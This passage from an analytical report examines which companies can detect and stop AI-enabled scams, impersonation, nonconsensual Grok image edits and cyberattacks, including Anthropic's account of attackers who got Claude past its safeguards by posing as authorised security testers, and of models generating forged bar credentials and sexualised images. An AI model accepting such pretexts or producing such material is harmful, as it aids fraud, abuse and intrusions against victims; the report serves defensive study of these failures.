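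Meta's experience in China is better evidence of what it could control. In a December 2025 article, Horwitz and Tham reported that scams and other banned adverts made up 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China in 2024. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Meta also let in new Chinese ad agencies for a time, so the team's absence may not explain the whole increase. Still, the company had shown that it could halve the share within months.

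#### What happened next

In a letter of 22 November 2025, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate. At the end of December, a Reuters article in Carrier Management (2025) reported that Meta staff had tried to make scam adverts "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. If so, a regulator that searched Meta's public collection of adverts could have concluded that fraud was falling when it was only harder to find.

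In April 2026, the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law (PPC Land, *Consumer group sues Meta over scam ads that fund billions in revenue*). Santa Clara County in California sued in May, alleging that Meta's algorithms steer deceptive adverts towards people who have clicked on scams before, according to a summary by BLB&G, a law firm on the county's side (*Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role*, 2026).

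Meta said the consumer group's allegations "misrepresent the reality of our work", according to *Consumer watchdog group files suit alleging Meta profited on ads for scams* (2026). Meta also pointed to changes it had announced in March, saying it was verifying more advertisers and had begun to stop adverts for financial services from steering people into private messages. The Date Bait scammers also steered people into private messages, but the rule would not have applied to them because they were advertising a dating service.

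Verifying every advertiser would cost Meta about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, according to The Next Web (2026). Verification also would not stop every scammer. A consultancy that Meta hired found that advertisers in China already used AI to produce false documents.

### What a bank can tell from a payment

A bank has the best record of a victim's loss, but it usually can't see the lie behind it. When a Date Bait victim paid a "hotel deposit", he presumably logged in as himself and approved the payment. A check that the payee's name matched the account number would probably have passed, because the mentor could give him the right name.

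The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the final compromise text of the EU's new payment rules, says an unusual payment is not enough by itself to justify suspecting fraud. Such a payment should alert the bank, which may need to investigate further and contact the customer. Honest customers also make unusual payments, for instance when they buy a car or help a relative.

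The bank can phone the customer to find out what it doesn't know, such as whether he has met the person he is paying or whether someone promised him a bonus for the transfer. But a scammer who has spent weeks gaining the customer's trust may have told him what to answer. The bank may also have no time to ask, because an instant euro transfer has to arrive within ten seconds. In that case, the EU rules let the bank decide from its own monitoring and whatever else it knows.

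Delays can help even when the bank does not suspect anything. Under the EU rules, a customer who raises a spending limit remotely must wait four hours for it to take effect, unless they opted out beforehand. Four hours may be long enough for someone to recover from a panicky call about a hacked account. The delay would do less for a Date Bait victim, who has already been paying for "tasks" and believes in the prize.

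The receiving bank can still stop a payment after the victim's bank has sent it. If it has good reason to suspect fraud, it can withhold the money from its customer and send it back. In Date Bait, the receiving bank could have compared payments from many victims, while each victim's own bank might have seen only one.

### How scam laws divide the duties

Australia and the European Union are both writing laws that impose duties on several layers. The table shows where each scheme stood in the autumn of 2026.

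| | Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | EU Payment Services Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams | Monitor payments, check payees' names and refund customers whom a fraudster deceived by posing as their bank |
| Platforms | The same duties, for social media, messaging and search services | For very large platforms and search engines, check that financial advertisers are authorised. For online platforms, repay banks in some cases after leaving reported fraud online |
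| Phone carriers | The same duties | Take measures against impersonation, such as false caller IDs |
| Status | In force, with most duties starting on 31 March 2027 | Not yet law |

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. A legal instrument naming the first sectors covered took effect on 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). The detailed codes were still in preparation when ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, published its *Scams Prevention Framework*. ASIC expects some further duties to start by the end of 2027. Martin's *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (2026) reports that a national complaints body is preparing to hear scam cases from March 2027. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million per breach, and victims will also be able to sue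 for damages.

The EU rules are further behind. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament still had to hold its second reading. Ecovis expects the regulation to apply about 21 months after publication (*RegRally Insights*, 2026), so even if the EU published it in January 2027, it would not apply until around October 2028.

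#### Would these laws have helped a Date Bait victim?

Australia's duties could cover the adverts, the Telegram messages and the bank transfers if the framework regulates the companies' services. The EU's are narrower. The EU gives a full refund to people deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but a Date Bait victim could not claim it because the scammers posed as a dating service. According to Ecovis, a bank may also have to repay a customer if it failed to take adequate steps to prevent fraud. The EU's check on advertisers covers only financial services, so it would not have applied to the scammers' adverts.

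The EU's rule on reported content could matter more. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that if a platform knew of fraudulent content from a report and did not remove it, the platform can owe money to a bank that has refunded a victim. Such a rule would make it expensive to ignore reports in the way Meta's 2023 document describes, but it would not help people whom a scam reaches before anyone reports it.

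The bank also has to find out which platform carried the scam. Galvin and Kiley, in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules*, expect that Australian victims will ask their bank for compensation without helping it identify the platform or phone carrier that connected them to the scammer. Banks could ask for a screenshot of the advert or the name of the Telegram account when a customer reports a loss. This is probably the easiest way to connect the companies' records because, as in the dating-app case, the customer may be the only one who has seen every stage.

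Australia has proposed to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, without a full investigation. The 20.5 million rupiah demanded in one letter would fall under that limit. Automatic refunds would spare many victims a long argument about fault, but if nobody investigates the small losses, the platforms may never learn which adverts caused them.

Both schemes also leave gaps at the other end of the chain. Australia's first sectors do not include AI hosts, so the framework would not clearly require a host with a list of victims to warn anyone. GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, an analysis of the government's November 2025 proposals by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, notes that the first sectors also exclude dating apps and online marketplaces. Including dating apps would have made little difference in Date Bait, where the scammers owned the dating sites, but legitimate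 dating apps can also carry a scammer's first message.

The completed table below applies the procedure to Date Bait and adds a row for phishing. Entries for companies other than OpenAI are inferences.

| Event | Who can observe it | Who can stop it | What is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers write the adverts | Hardly anyone, since the text suits a real dating service | OpenAI, but another tool could write them | The purpose of the text |
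| Adverts run on social media | Social network, from the advertiser's history, the link and complaints | Social network, by checking the advertiser or removing the adverts | New advertisers, and suspects below the threshold for a ban |
| Chatbot sends men to Telegram | OpenAI, if the instructions or other work on the account reveal the scam | OpenAI, by cutting off the API customer | Chatbots that run on another company's model |
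| Workers build trust on Telegram | Telegram, from repeated contacts and blocking | Telegram, by closing the accounts | Small operations, and workers who change accounts often |
| Scammers write daily reports on victims | OpenAI, from the names and "kill" values | OpenAI can end its model's part, but only a warning or a blocked payment protects the victims | Reports that scammers write elsewhere, and whether the figures are true |
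| Victim pays for "tasks" | Receiving bank, from many unrelated payers. The victim's bank has only a weak signal | Either bank, by holding or returning the money | The reason for each payment |
| Victim makes the final payment | Victim's bank, if the amount is unusual and the customer answers its questions honestly | Victim's bank before the transfer, or the receiving bank before the money moves on | Instant transfers, coached customers and losses that nobody reports |
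| Phishing email arrives | Email provider, from the sender, the link and the number of recipients | Email provider, by blocking it, or the bank, by declining a later payment | Small batches from new domains |

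## Impersonation

Impersonation involves a real person or organisation, who can complain that their name was taken, unlike the invented women and mentors in Date Bait. Whether it is harmful usually depends on whether that person or organisation agreed. An actor can license a clone of her voice for audiobooks, and an assistant can write letters in his employer's name, but a fraudster may ask a model for exactly the same recording or letter. Parody and news reporting often need no consent, but most other cases depend on it, and the host's record doesn't show whether it was given.

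The person whose face or voice is copied knows whether they consented, but usually learns about the copy late or never. A company can ask for proof of consent before it makes the copy. It can also infer whether the person consented from the accounts involved, for instance when one user asks to edit another user's selfie. Otherwise, someone has to find the copy afterwards and ask the person.

### Operation "False Witness"

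"False Witness" is OpenAI's name for a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to another scam. The scammers, who very likely worked from Cambodia, offered to recover the losses through at least six fake law firms. They posed as both real and invented lawyers. Someone connected with the scam also built a copy of the FBI's website for reporting internet crime, with a "file a complaint" button that opened a Telegram chat.

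In the chats, the scammers claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised them and promised to charge nothing until victims had all their money back. They then asked for a 15% "service fee", a deposit or a consultation fee, payable in cryptocurrency. ChatGPT mostly translated these messages, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. It also produced attorney registration records, a New York State Bar Association membership card, and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from asking anyone else for advice.

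The translations were weak evidence of impersonation, since real lawyers have foreign clients. The card was much better evidence, because a real lawyer gets a membership card from the association and doesn't need to generate one. Some people who ask for such a card may be making a film prop, but refusing them does little harm. OpenAI's model made the card anyway, and OpenAI does not say whether the request helped its investigators find the accounts.

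The web host of the false FBI site could have identified it by its address, without knowing anything about consent, because the real site has a .gov address, which only government bodies can register. An ad network could have looked up each advertised lawyer in the state's register. That would have exposed the invented lawyers, but for a real attorney it would have confirmed only that the attorney exists and has a licence. To find out whether the attorney had agreed to the advert, the network would have had to contact them using the details in the register instead of those supplied by the advertiser.

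The bar association could have said whether the card was genuine if anyone had sent it a copy. Membership in New York's association is voluntary, so the courts' register is a better place to check a licence. The confidentiality agreements were a way to keep victims from making such checks. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms eventually published warnings.

Consent is easiest to establish when the impersonated party runs the model. According to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network*, Google accuses a group of using Gemini in a fraud that involved thousands of fake websites, some imitating Google and YouTube. Google knew whether it had consented to being imitated. The group also imitated the US Postal Service and a New York road-toll system, and Google would have had to ask those organizations whether they had consented, or guess.

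### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The calls displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who learned of them when people called her back.

Investigators traced the voice and the calls separately. Pindrop, a voice-security firm, analysed a recording and concluded that the voice came from software made by ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which reportedly suspended the account responsible. Others traced the calls to a Texas carrier, Lingo Telecom, and its customer, another Texas company. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the calls after a New Orleans magician told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer. ElevenLabs'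 records would therefore presumably have identified the magician, while Lingo's would have identified the company that placed the calls.

ElevenLabs could have recognised the president's voice and suspected, without asking for a consent form, that a stranger had no permission to clone it. Later that year, it began blocking clones of some political candidates. That approach works for a short list of famous people but doesn't protect a grandson whose voice a fraudster has copied from a video.

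Lingo instead had to judge whether its customer had consent to use Sullivan's number. American carriers attach a rating to calls to show how sure they are that the caller may use the number, and Lingo gave these calls the highest rating. It later agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. The regulator had ruled in February 2024 that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. That law generally requires consent from the person who answers the phone, not from the person whose voice is imitated, and Biden never consented to the imitation. The consent of the person who answers is easier for a caller to document.

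### Consent checks for cloned voices

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies took no basic steps to stop people cloning a voice without permission. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice.

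A tick-box may help in a later lawsuit, but a fraudster ticks it as readily as an audiobook narrator does.

The other two companies asked for more. Resemble AI required audio recorded live, but the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer, NBC Miami reports. Descript made the user record a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami calls somewhat effective because it is hard to fake without another cloning service. But the same test had shown that other cloning services were easy to find.

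Descript was weaker at identifying its users. Claburn notes in The Register that Descript, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked new users only for a name and an email address. A company can therefore have fair evidence that a speaker agreed to be cloned without knowing who is using the clone. For tracing a fraud, not knowing the user may be a bigger problem than weak evidence of consent.

The test shows which checks existed, not how often people misused the products, and some of the companies have probably changed their checks since. Some large providers already do more. Microsoft requires a recorded statement from the speaker for its custom voices and compares the voice in it with the sample. OpenAI and Google also ask for a recorded statement and restrict who can use the feature. With these checks, the host has the missing fact on record before the clone exists. The checks also exclude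 people with a good reason to clone the voice of someone who can no longer read out a statement, such as a patient who has lost the ability to speak. Someone who runs an open-weight voice model at home can skip them.

### Grok on X

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model has no information about consent also applies here, but the companies around this model knew much more than a host usually does.

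The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law, describes the roles of two companies with the same parent. xAI developed Grok and operated its account on X, @Grok, as well as a separate Grok app and website. X Corp. ran the social network and a private version of the chatbot inside it. When someone tagged @Grok beneath a photo, the same corporate group was therefore developer, host, app builder and distribution platform, and it automatically published the result in the same public thread.

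#### How many images

Between 31 December and 8 January, @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

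The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about three million. This estimate is higher partly because it also counts men and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

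Neither count measures consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes the group's warning that it had not examined the prompts or the original photos, so some of the pictures may show adults who asked for them, or people who do not exist. The requests are better evidence. The Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters of a sample of roughly 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher in Dublin, asked for nonconsensual edits of real women or minors. That sample is small, and a researcher looking for such requests may have found more of them than a random search would.

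#### What the companies could tell

The researcher could judge consent because the thread contained the evidence. Users asked Grok to remove a woman's clothes in replies to a selfie she had posted. X knew which account had posted the photo, which account had requested the edit and what the request was. If the two accounts differ and the request is to undress the woman in the photo, she probably did not agree. Some of the women replied that they had not, including one who wrote on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission."

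The companies told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December and began their crisis protocol that day. The @Grok account apologised for a sexualised picture of two young girls. Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. All 4.4 million images in the New York Times count date from after the companies detected the harm.

xAI could also control which photos @Grok edited. Until it had better filters, it could have limited @Grok to photos posted by the person asking. This would have annoyed people who wanted to change the background of a friend's holiday picture, and it would not have stopped anyone who first re-posted a stranger's photo. But it would have stopped the edits made directly in reply to women's selfies, without a new way to recognise nudity.

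xAI instead restricted @Grok's image tool to paying users on 8 January, 11 days after the protocol began. A subscription shows that the user has a payment card, not that the woman in the photo agreed. xAI says it also blocked sexualised deepfakes on @Grok that day and extended the block to its other versions on 14 January. X then announced that Grok would no longer put real people in bikinis, though, as Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* points out, only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Conger and colleagues found that @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis after that but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

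X told the commissioner in March that violations had fallen by about half, without saying half of what. xAI could not estimate the number of harmful images made on its separate app and website, and said it had no reliable way to count them. Outsiders could count the images on X because @Grok posted them publicly, but they could not count images that users made in private.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Grok sometimes generated sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented. A host usually defends itself by saying it did not know the decisive fact, but here the user had stated the lack of consent in the prompt.

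#### Why nothing stopped it sooner

xAI's privacy assessment mentioned sexual exploitation but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a low risk. xAI relied partly on limiting what people could do without logging in, so that it could ban a bad actor's account. It did not consider that very large numbers of ordinary users might join in. It also did not assess @Grok separately, because it saw the account as only another way to reach the same tool. The commissioner disagreed, because a picture made in the app stays private unless the user shares it, while @Grok published every picture in the thread.

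Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X never assessed Grok in its annual risk reports to the European Union. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The episode also increased X's traffic. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

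#### What regulators found

xAI and X argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner rejected this because the companies built, ran and profited from the tool, and found that both had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's images without valid consent. The findings accept that checking consent may be impractical on a general social network. In that case, the commissioner reasoned, the companies needed safeguards strong enough to prevent the images altogether. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the image tool, but agreed to yearly outside audits. In June 2026 the commissioner still considered the matter unresolved.

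Britain's regulator could investigate the platform but not the model's developer, although both belonged to the same group. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened a case against X on 12 January and decided three weeks later that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act does not cover images a chatbot makes for one person in a private exchange. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that before the investigation the regulator did not know what Grok had done: "it just appeared". His evidence is in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

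By early December 2026, Ofcom had not announced a final decision, and the European Commission's case, opened in January, was still ongoing. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators do not enforce existing ones, which already required X to assess such risks.

### Watermarks and provenance

When one company makes an image and another distributes it, the maker can attach what it knows about the image to the file. One method is signed provenance data, usually in a format called C2PA or Content Credentials.

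1. The image generator writes a short record of how it made the picture, including the fact that it used AI.
2. It adds a hash of the picture and signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
3. A platform that receives the file checks the signature and computes the hash again. If they match, nobody has changed the picture or the record since.

The signed record is hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot does not include it, and many services strip such data when they compress an upload. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is harder to remove because it is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound itself. It can survive some cropping and compression, but only someone with the right detector can find it, and a person running an open-weight model can often turn watermarking off. A phone call has no file to carry signed data, so only a watermark in the sound could have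 reached the voters in New Hampshire, and their phones would have needed a detector.

Platforms also have to use the provenance data they receive. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with its Content Credentials intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and it put the notice in the video's description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had labelled only about 30% of the roughly 500 AI-generated posts it had put on them. At the time, most of what the makers knew about the content's origin was lost at or after upload. Both tests are more than a year old, and the platforms may do better now.

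Better labels would help against deception, such as a forged bar card or a false video of a politician. They would not have helped the women on X. The pictures came from an account called @Grok, so everyone could see that an AI had made them, but they were still just as humiliating. A label shows that a picture is synthetic, but not whether the person in it agreed. A generator can pass on that information only if it has collected it. OpenAI's Sora video app, for example, launched in 2025 with a feature that let people record their own face and voice and choose who could use them.

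### Finding the copies and taking them down

If nobody asked the person beforehand, a platform can help them find the copy. YouTube opened its likeness detection to many of its creators in October 2025. In broad terms, a creator proves their identity with an official document and records a short video of their face. YouTube then looks for the face in new uploads and shows the creator the matches, and the creator decides whether to ask for a removal.

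The creator reviews the matches, and only they can say whether they consented. Removing matches automatically would be a mistake because many will be innocent, such as news clips or the creator's own material. However, the creator has to give YouTube a scan of their face to stop strangers from misusing their likeness, and someone who has never enrolled gets no warning.

Another method starts from a known image. StopNCII, a service for adults, computes a hash of an intimate picture on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating platforms, which can then block copies. This works well when people repeatedly share the same file. Hashes could have stopped reposts of Grok's pictures, but Grok made a new picture for each request, and a hash of one would not have matched the next.

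In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must identify the image and include a signed statement that the person did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirements.

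That statement provides the missing fact, but only after publication. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so another 400,000 could have appeared in the two days allowed to remove one. The Act also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual acts, so it probably wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures.

Critics of the Act worry about false requests. A platform has little time to check a claim and is safe from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, so it has good reason to remove the picture before checking. For intimate images of private people this seems a reasonable tradeoff, since the platform can restore a picture it wrongly removed. It is more worrying if a public figure uses the process to suppress satire.

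Platforms also have to delete the image file when they remove a post. A week after X's first restrictions, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on the site, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when X had removed a post, anyone with the image's URL could still open it.

The table applies the procedure to these cases. Most entries for companies other than OpenAI, xAI and X are inferences.

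| Event | Who can observe it | Who can stop it | What is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers make a lawyer's credentials | OpenAI, from the request for a membership card | OpenAI, by refusing, but any image editor could make the card | Whether the named attorney agreed |
| A false FBI site goes online | Web host, from the FBI's name on an address that is not .gov | Web host, by closing the site | Sites for invented firms, which have no real owner to complain |
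| Adverts offer a lawyer's help | Ad network, if it contacts the attorney through the official register | Ad network, by holding the advert until the attorney answers | Real attorneys' names, if the network only looks them up |
| Someone clones a voice | Cloning company, if it matches a recorded consent statement to the sample | Cloning company, by refusing | Statements cloned elsewhere, and open-weight models |
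| A robocall goes out | Carrier, from the volume and the customer's right to the number. The number's owner, from calls back | Carrier, by blocking the calls | What the recording contains, and who ordered it |
| A user has @Grok undress someone in a photo | xAI and X, from the two accounts and the request | xAI, by refusing the edit, or X, by not publishing it | Photos that a stranger re-posts, and images made in the private app |
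| Copies spread | Platform, from a hash, a face match or the person's report | Platform, by removing the post and the file | Altered copies, and people who never find out |

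## Cyber misuse

A consultant hired by a hospital to test its defences looks for weak points, breaks in and finds out how far an intruder could get. A criminal does much the same without the hospital's permission. As with a cloned voice, the host's record doesn't show whether the hospital gave permission.

Intrusions leave much better records on the receiving side than romance scams do. A company's systems can log who signs in, which machines connect to each other and how much data leaves. The vendor of its antivirus or monitoring software may also recognise something from an attack on another customer.

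### From research to theft

An attacker usually begins by finding out what software the target runs and who works there. If a model does the searching, the model's host can see the target's name and the questions, while the target sees almost nothing because reading public web pages leaves little trace. Probing the target's servers leaves entries in its logs, but strangers probe internet servers constantly, so those entries are a weak warning.

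The attacker then builds or adapts tools. If a model writes them, the host has the code. The target has no record of a tool until the tool reaches one of the target's machines. The security vendor may then be able to collect a copy.

Once the attacker tries to get in, the target has more evidence. It has a record of each sign-in, though a sign-in with a stolen password can look like an employee working late. Once inside, the attacker moves from the first machine to others, which security specialists call lateral movement. The target may then notice an account opening systems it has never used, and later an unusual amount of data leaving the network.

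The host has a record of these later stages only to the extent that the attacker delegates them to a model. When an agent carries out the intrusion, the log of its tool calls includes the commands and the target's responses.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which attackers delegated most of the work to AI. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

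The group's software split each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude, which did 80–90% of the hands-on work by Anthropic's estimate. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anthropic had already reported a criminal who used Claude inside victims' networks that summer, but people directed that operation much more closely.

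Because the operators delegated the work to Claude, Anthropic had a great deal of evidence, including bursts of several operations per second, faster than any person could work. But each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic detected the campaign after it had begun, because the activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

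Anthropic could have misjudged the damage even with a complete log, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. A host that relied on the transcript might count a failed break-in as a success, but the target could check whether anyone had signed in.

According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for describing off-the-shelf techniques and containing no indicators of compromise. Such indicators are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises the lack of indicators.

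The complaint about techniques is fair but does not contradict Anthropic, which said the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic considered the automation to be the new part. The missing indicators are a more serious problem. Without them, a company that Anthropic had not contacted could not search its own records for the same intruders, and outsiders could not test Anthropic's account. MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attacks, has since listed the campaign, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's description and adds little independent support.

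Later cases make the claim of a turning point more believable. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says the same methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of what GTG-1002 built. That report does list indicators for several groups.

### Permission and verified access

The cover story about testing defences was not new. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the criminal who stole data that summer from organisations including hospitals and emergency services and threatened to publish it. At least 17 organisations may have been affected. A file of standing instructions described the user to Claude as an authorised security tester working under support contracts.

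Later, the same person had Claude study the victims' finances and write ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. Few honest testers need a ransom note that includes a real company's salary costs, so this request would be a strong sign of misuse. But he already had the data by the time he made it. A host has the best chance of preventing harm earlier, when the evidence is most ambiguous.

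On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks requests that have little legitimate use, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders, its Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue. As with the toxin researchers, the check is supposed to supply a fact that the prompt lacks. Blocking every ambiguous request would mostly hurt defenders, who need to find holes in their systems before criminals do.

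Several attackers might have passed an identity check. Anthropic identified two members of one Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. In a different case, a criminal claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, while also breaking into and extorting them. If the claim was true, he had the track record of a professional researcher.

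Proof that a user has permission to test a system would be more useful than proof of the user's profession, because permission applies to a particular target. Suppose a clinic's contract lets a consultant test three servers during the first two weeks of March. A host that had confirmed the contract with the clinic could compare those servers and dates with the agent's tool calls. It could then see that a command sent to a fourth server, or on 20 March, fell outside the contract, even if the command was identical to an authorised one.

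This comparison has limits. An attacker who runs the tools on his own machine can disguise which server a command will reach. Consultants may also be unwilling to name their clients, and a company fighting off an intruder at night can't wait for paperwork.

Some security work has no outside target. The Chinese-speaking group studied a major security product in its own lab and found several previously unknown flaws. Honest researchers do this too, and the work requires no access to anyone else's network until someone uses the flaws.

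Verified access is also a target for theft. After breaking into one AI vendor, a Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but a host that offers a less restricted model has to protect approved users' accounts as well as vet the users.

### The 832 banned accounts

Single cases show what is possible but not what attackers usually do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The sample excludes attackers Anthropic missed and banned accounts with too little detail to classify their activity.

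They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK framework, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. This produced 13,873 observations. Most accounts used Claude for preparation:

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a target's defences | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

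A target would have no record of most of the tool-building, and Anthropic would have little record of lateral movement that attackers did by hand. It's unclear how many of these people stopped after preparing, and how many continued without Claude or with another company's model.

#### How the risk ratings moved

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Multiplying these scores would give zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim, although a host would want to catch that person before there was one. The total therefore measures how worrying a case is rather than the chance that an attack will succeed.

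The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the increase. Users also asked for less help with building tools and phishing, and more help with finding accounts inside networks. This shift fits the researchers' view that attackers were handing live operations to the model. The data don't show that the number of attackers grew, because the sample is drawn from accounts that Anthropic caught.

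#### Why skill was a poor guide

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators have long treated a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government and a crude one as the work of amateurs. In the 832 accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill explained about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more.

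The obvious explanation is that the model now supplies much of the skill. A person who doesn't understand a company's network can tell an agent to find the customer database and let it work out how. The study's scoring and sample could also weaken the correlation. Experts may need less from the model, which lowers one part of their score, and a sample of people who got caught may underrepresent the most skilled attackers. The result is therefore weak evidence that skill no longer matters to attackers in general, though it is a good reason not to dismiss a clumsy user.

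Lateral movement was a better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which gives heavy weight to such hands-on work.

The study also contains no honest accounts, so it can't be used to estimate the false positive rate in the formula used earlier to test signals. Consultants also move between machines when they test a network, so lateral movement may distinguish dangerous attackers from minor ones but not either of them from a consultant.

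### A Russian operation from both ends

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, is a rare case where a host and a security vendor both published their findings. Anthropic had evidence that the group built and ran its tools. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The people involved mainly adjusted the instructions that drove the automated work.

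In July, Microsoft (2026) described one of the group's methods from the targets' side. Since early May, it had observed attackers redirecting people using Wi-Fi in hotels and similar places to fake update screens that delivered malware or to imitations of Microsoft's sign-in pages. Microsoft attributed this to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

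Microsoft had not yet established how the attackers first got into the Wi-Fi networks. It noticed that many of the networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suggested that the attackers might have reached a shared service. Anthropic later reported that the group had used stolen administrator logins to compromise at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which is probably how it got in.

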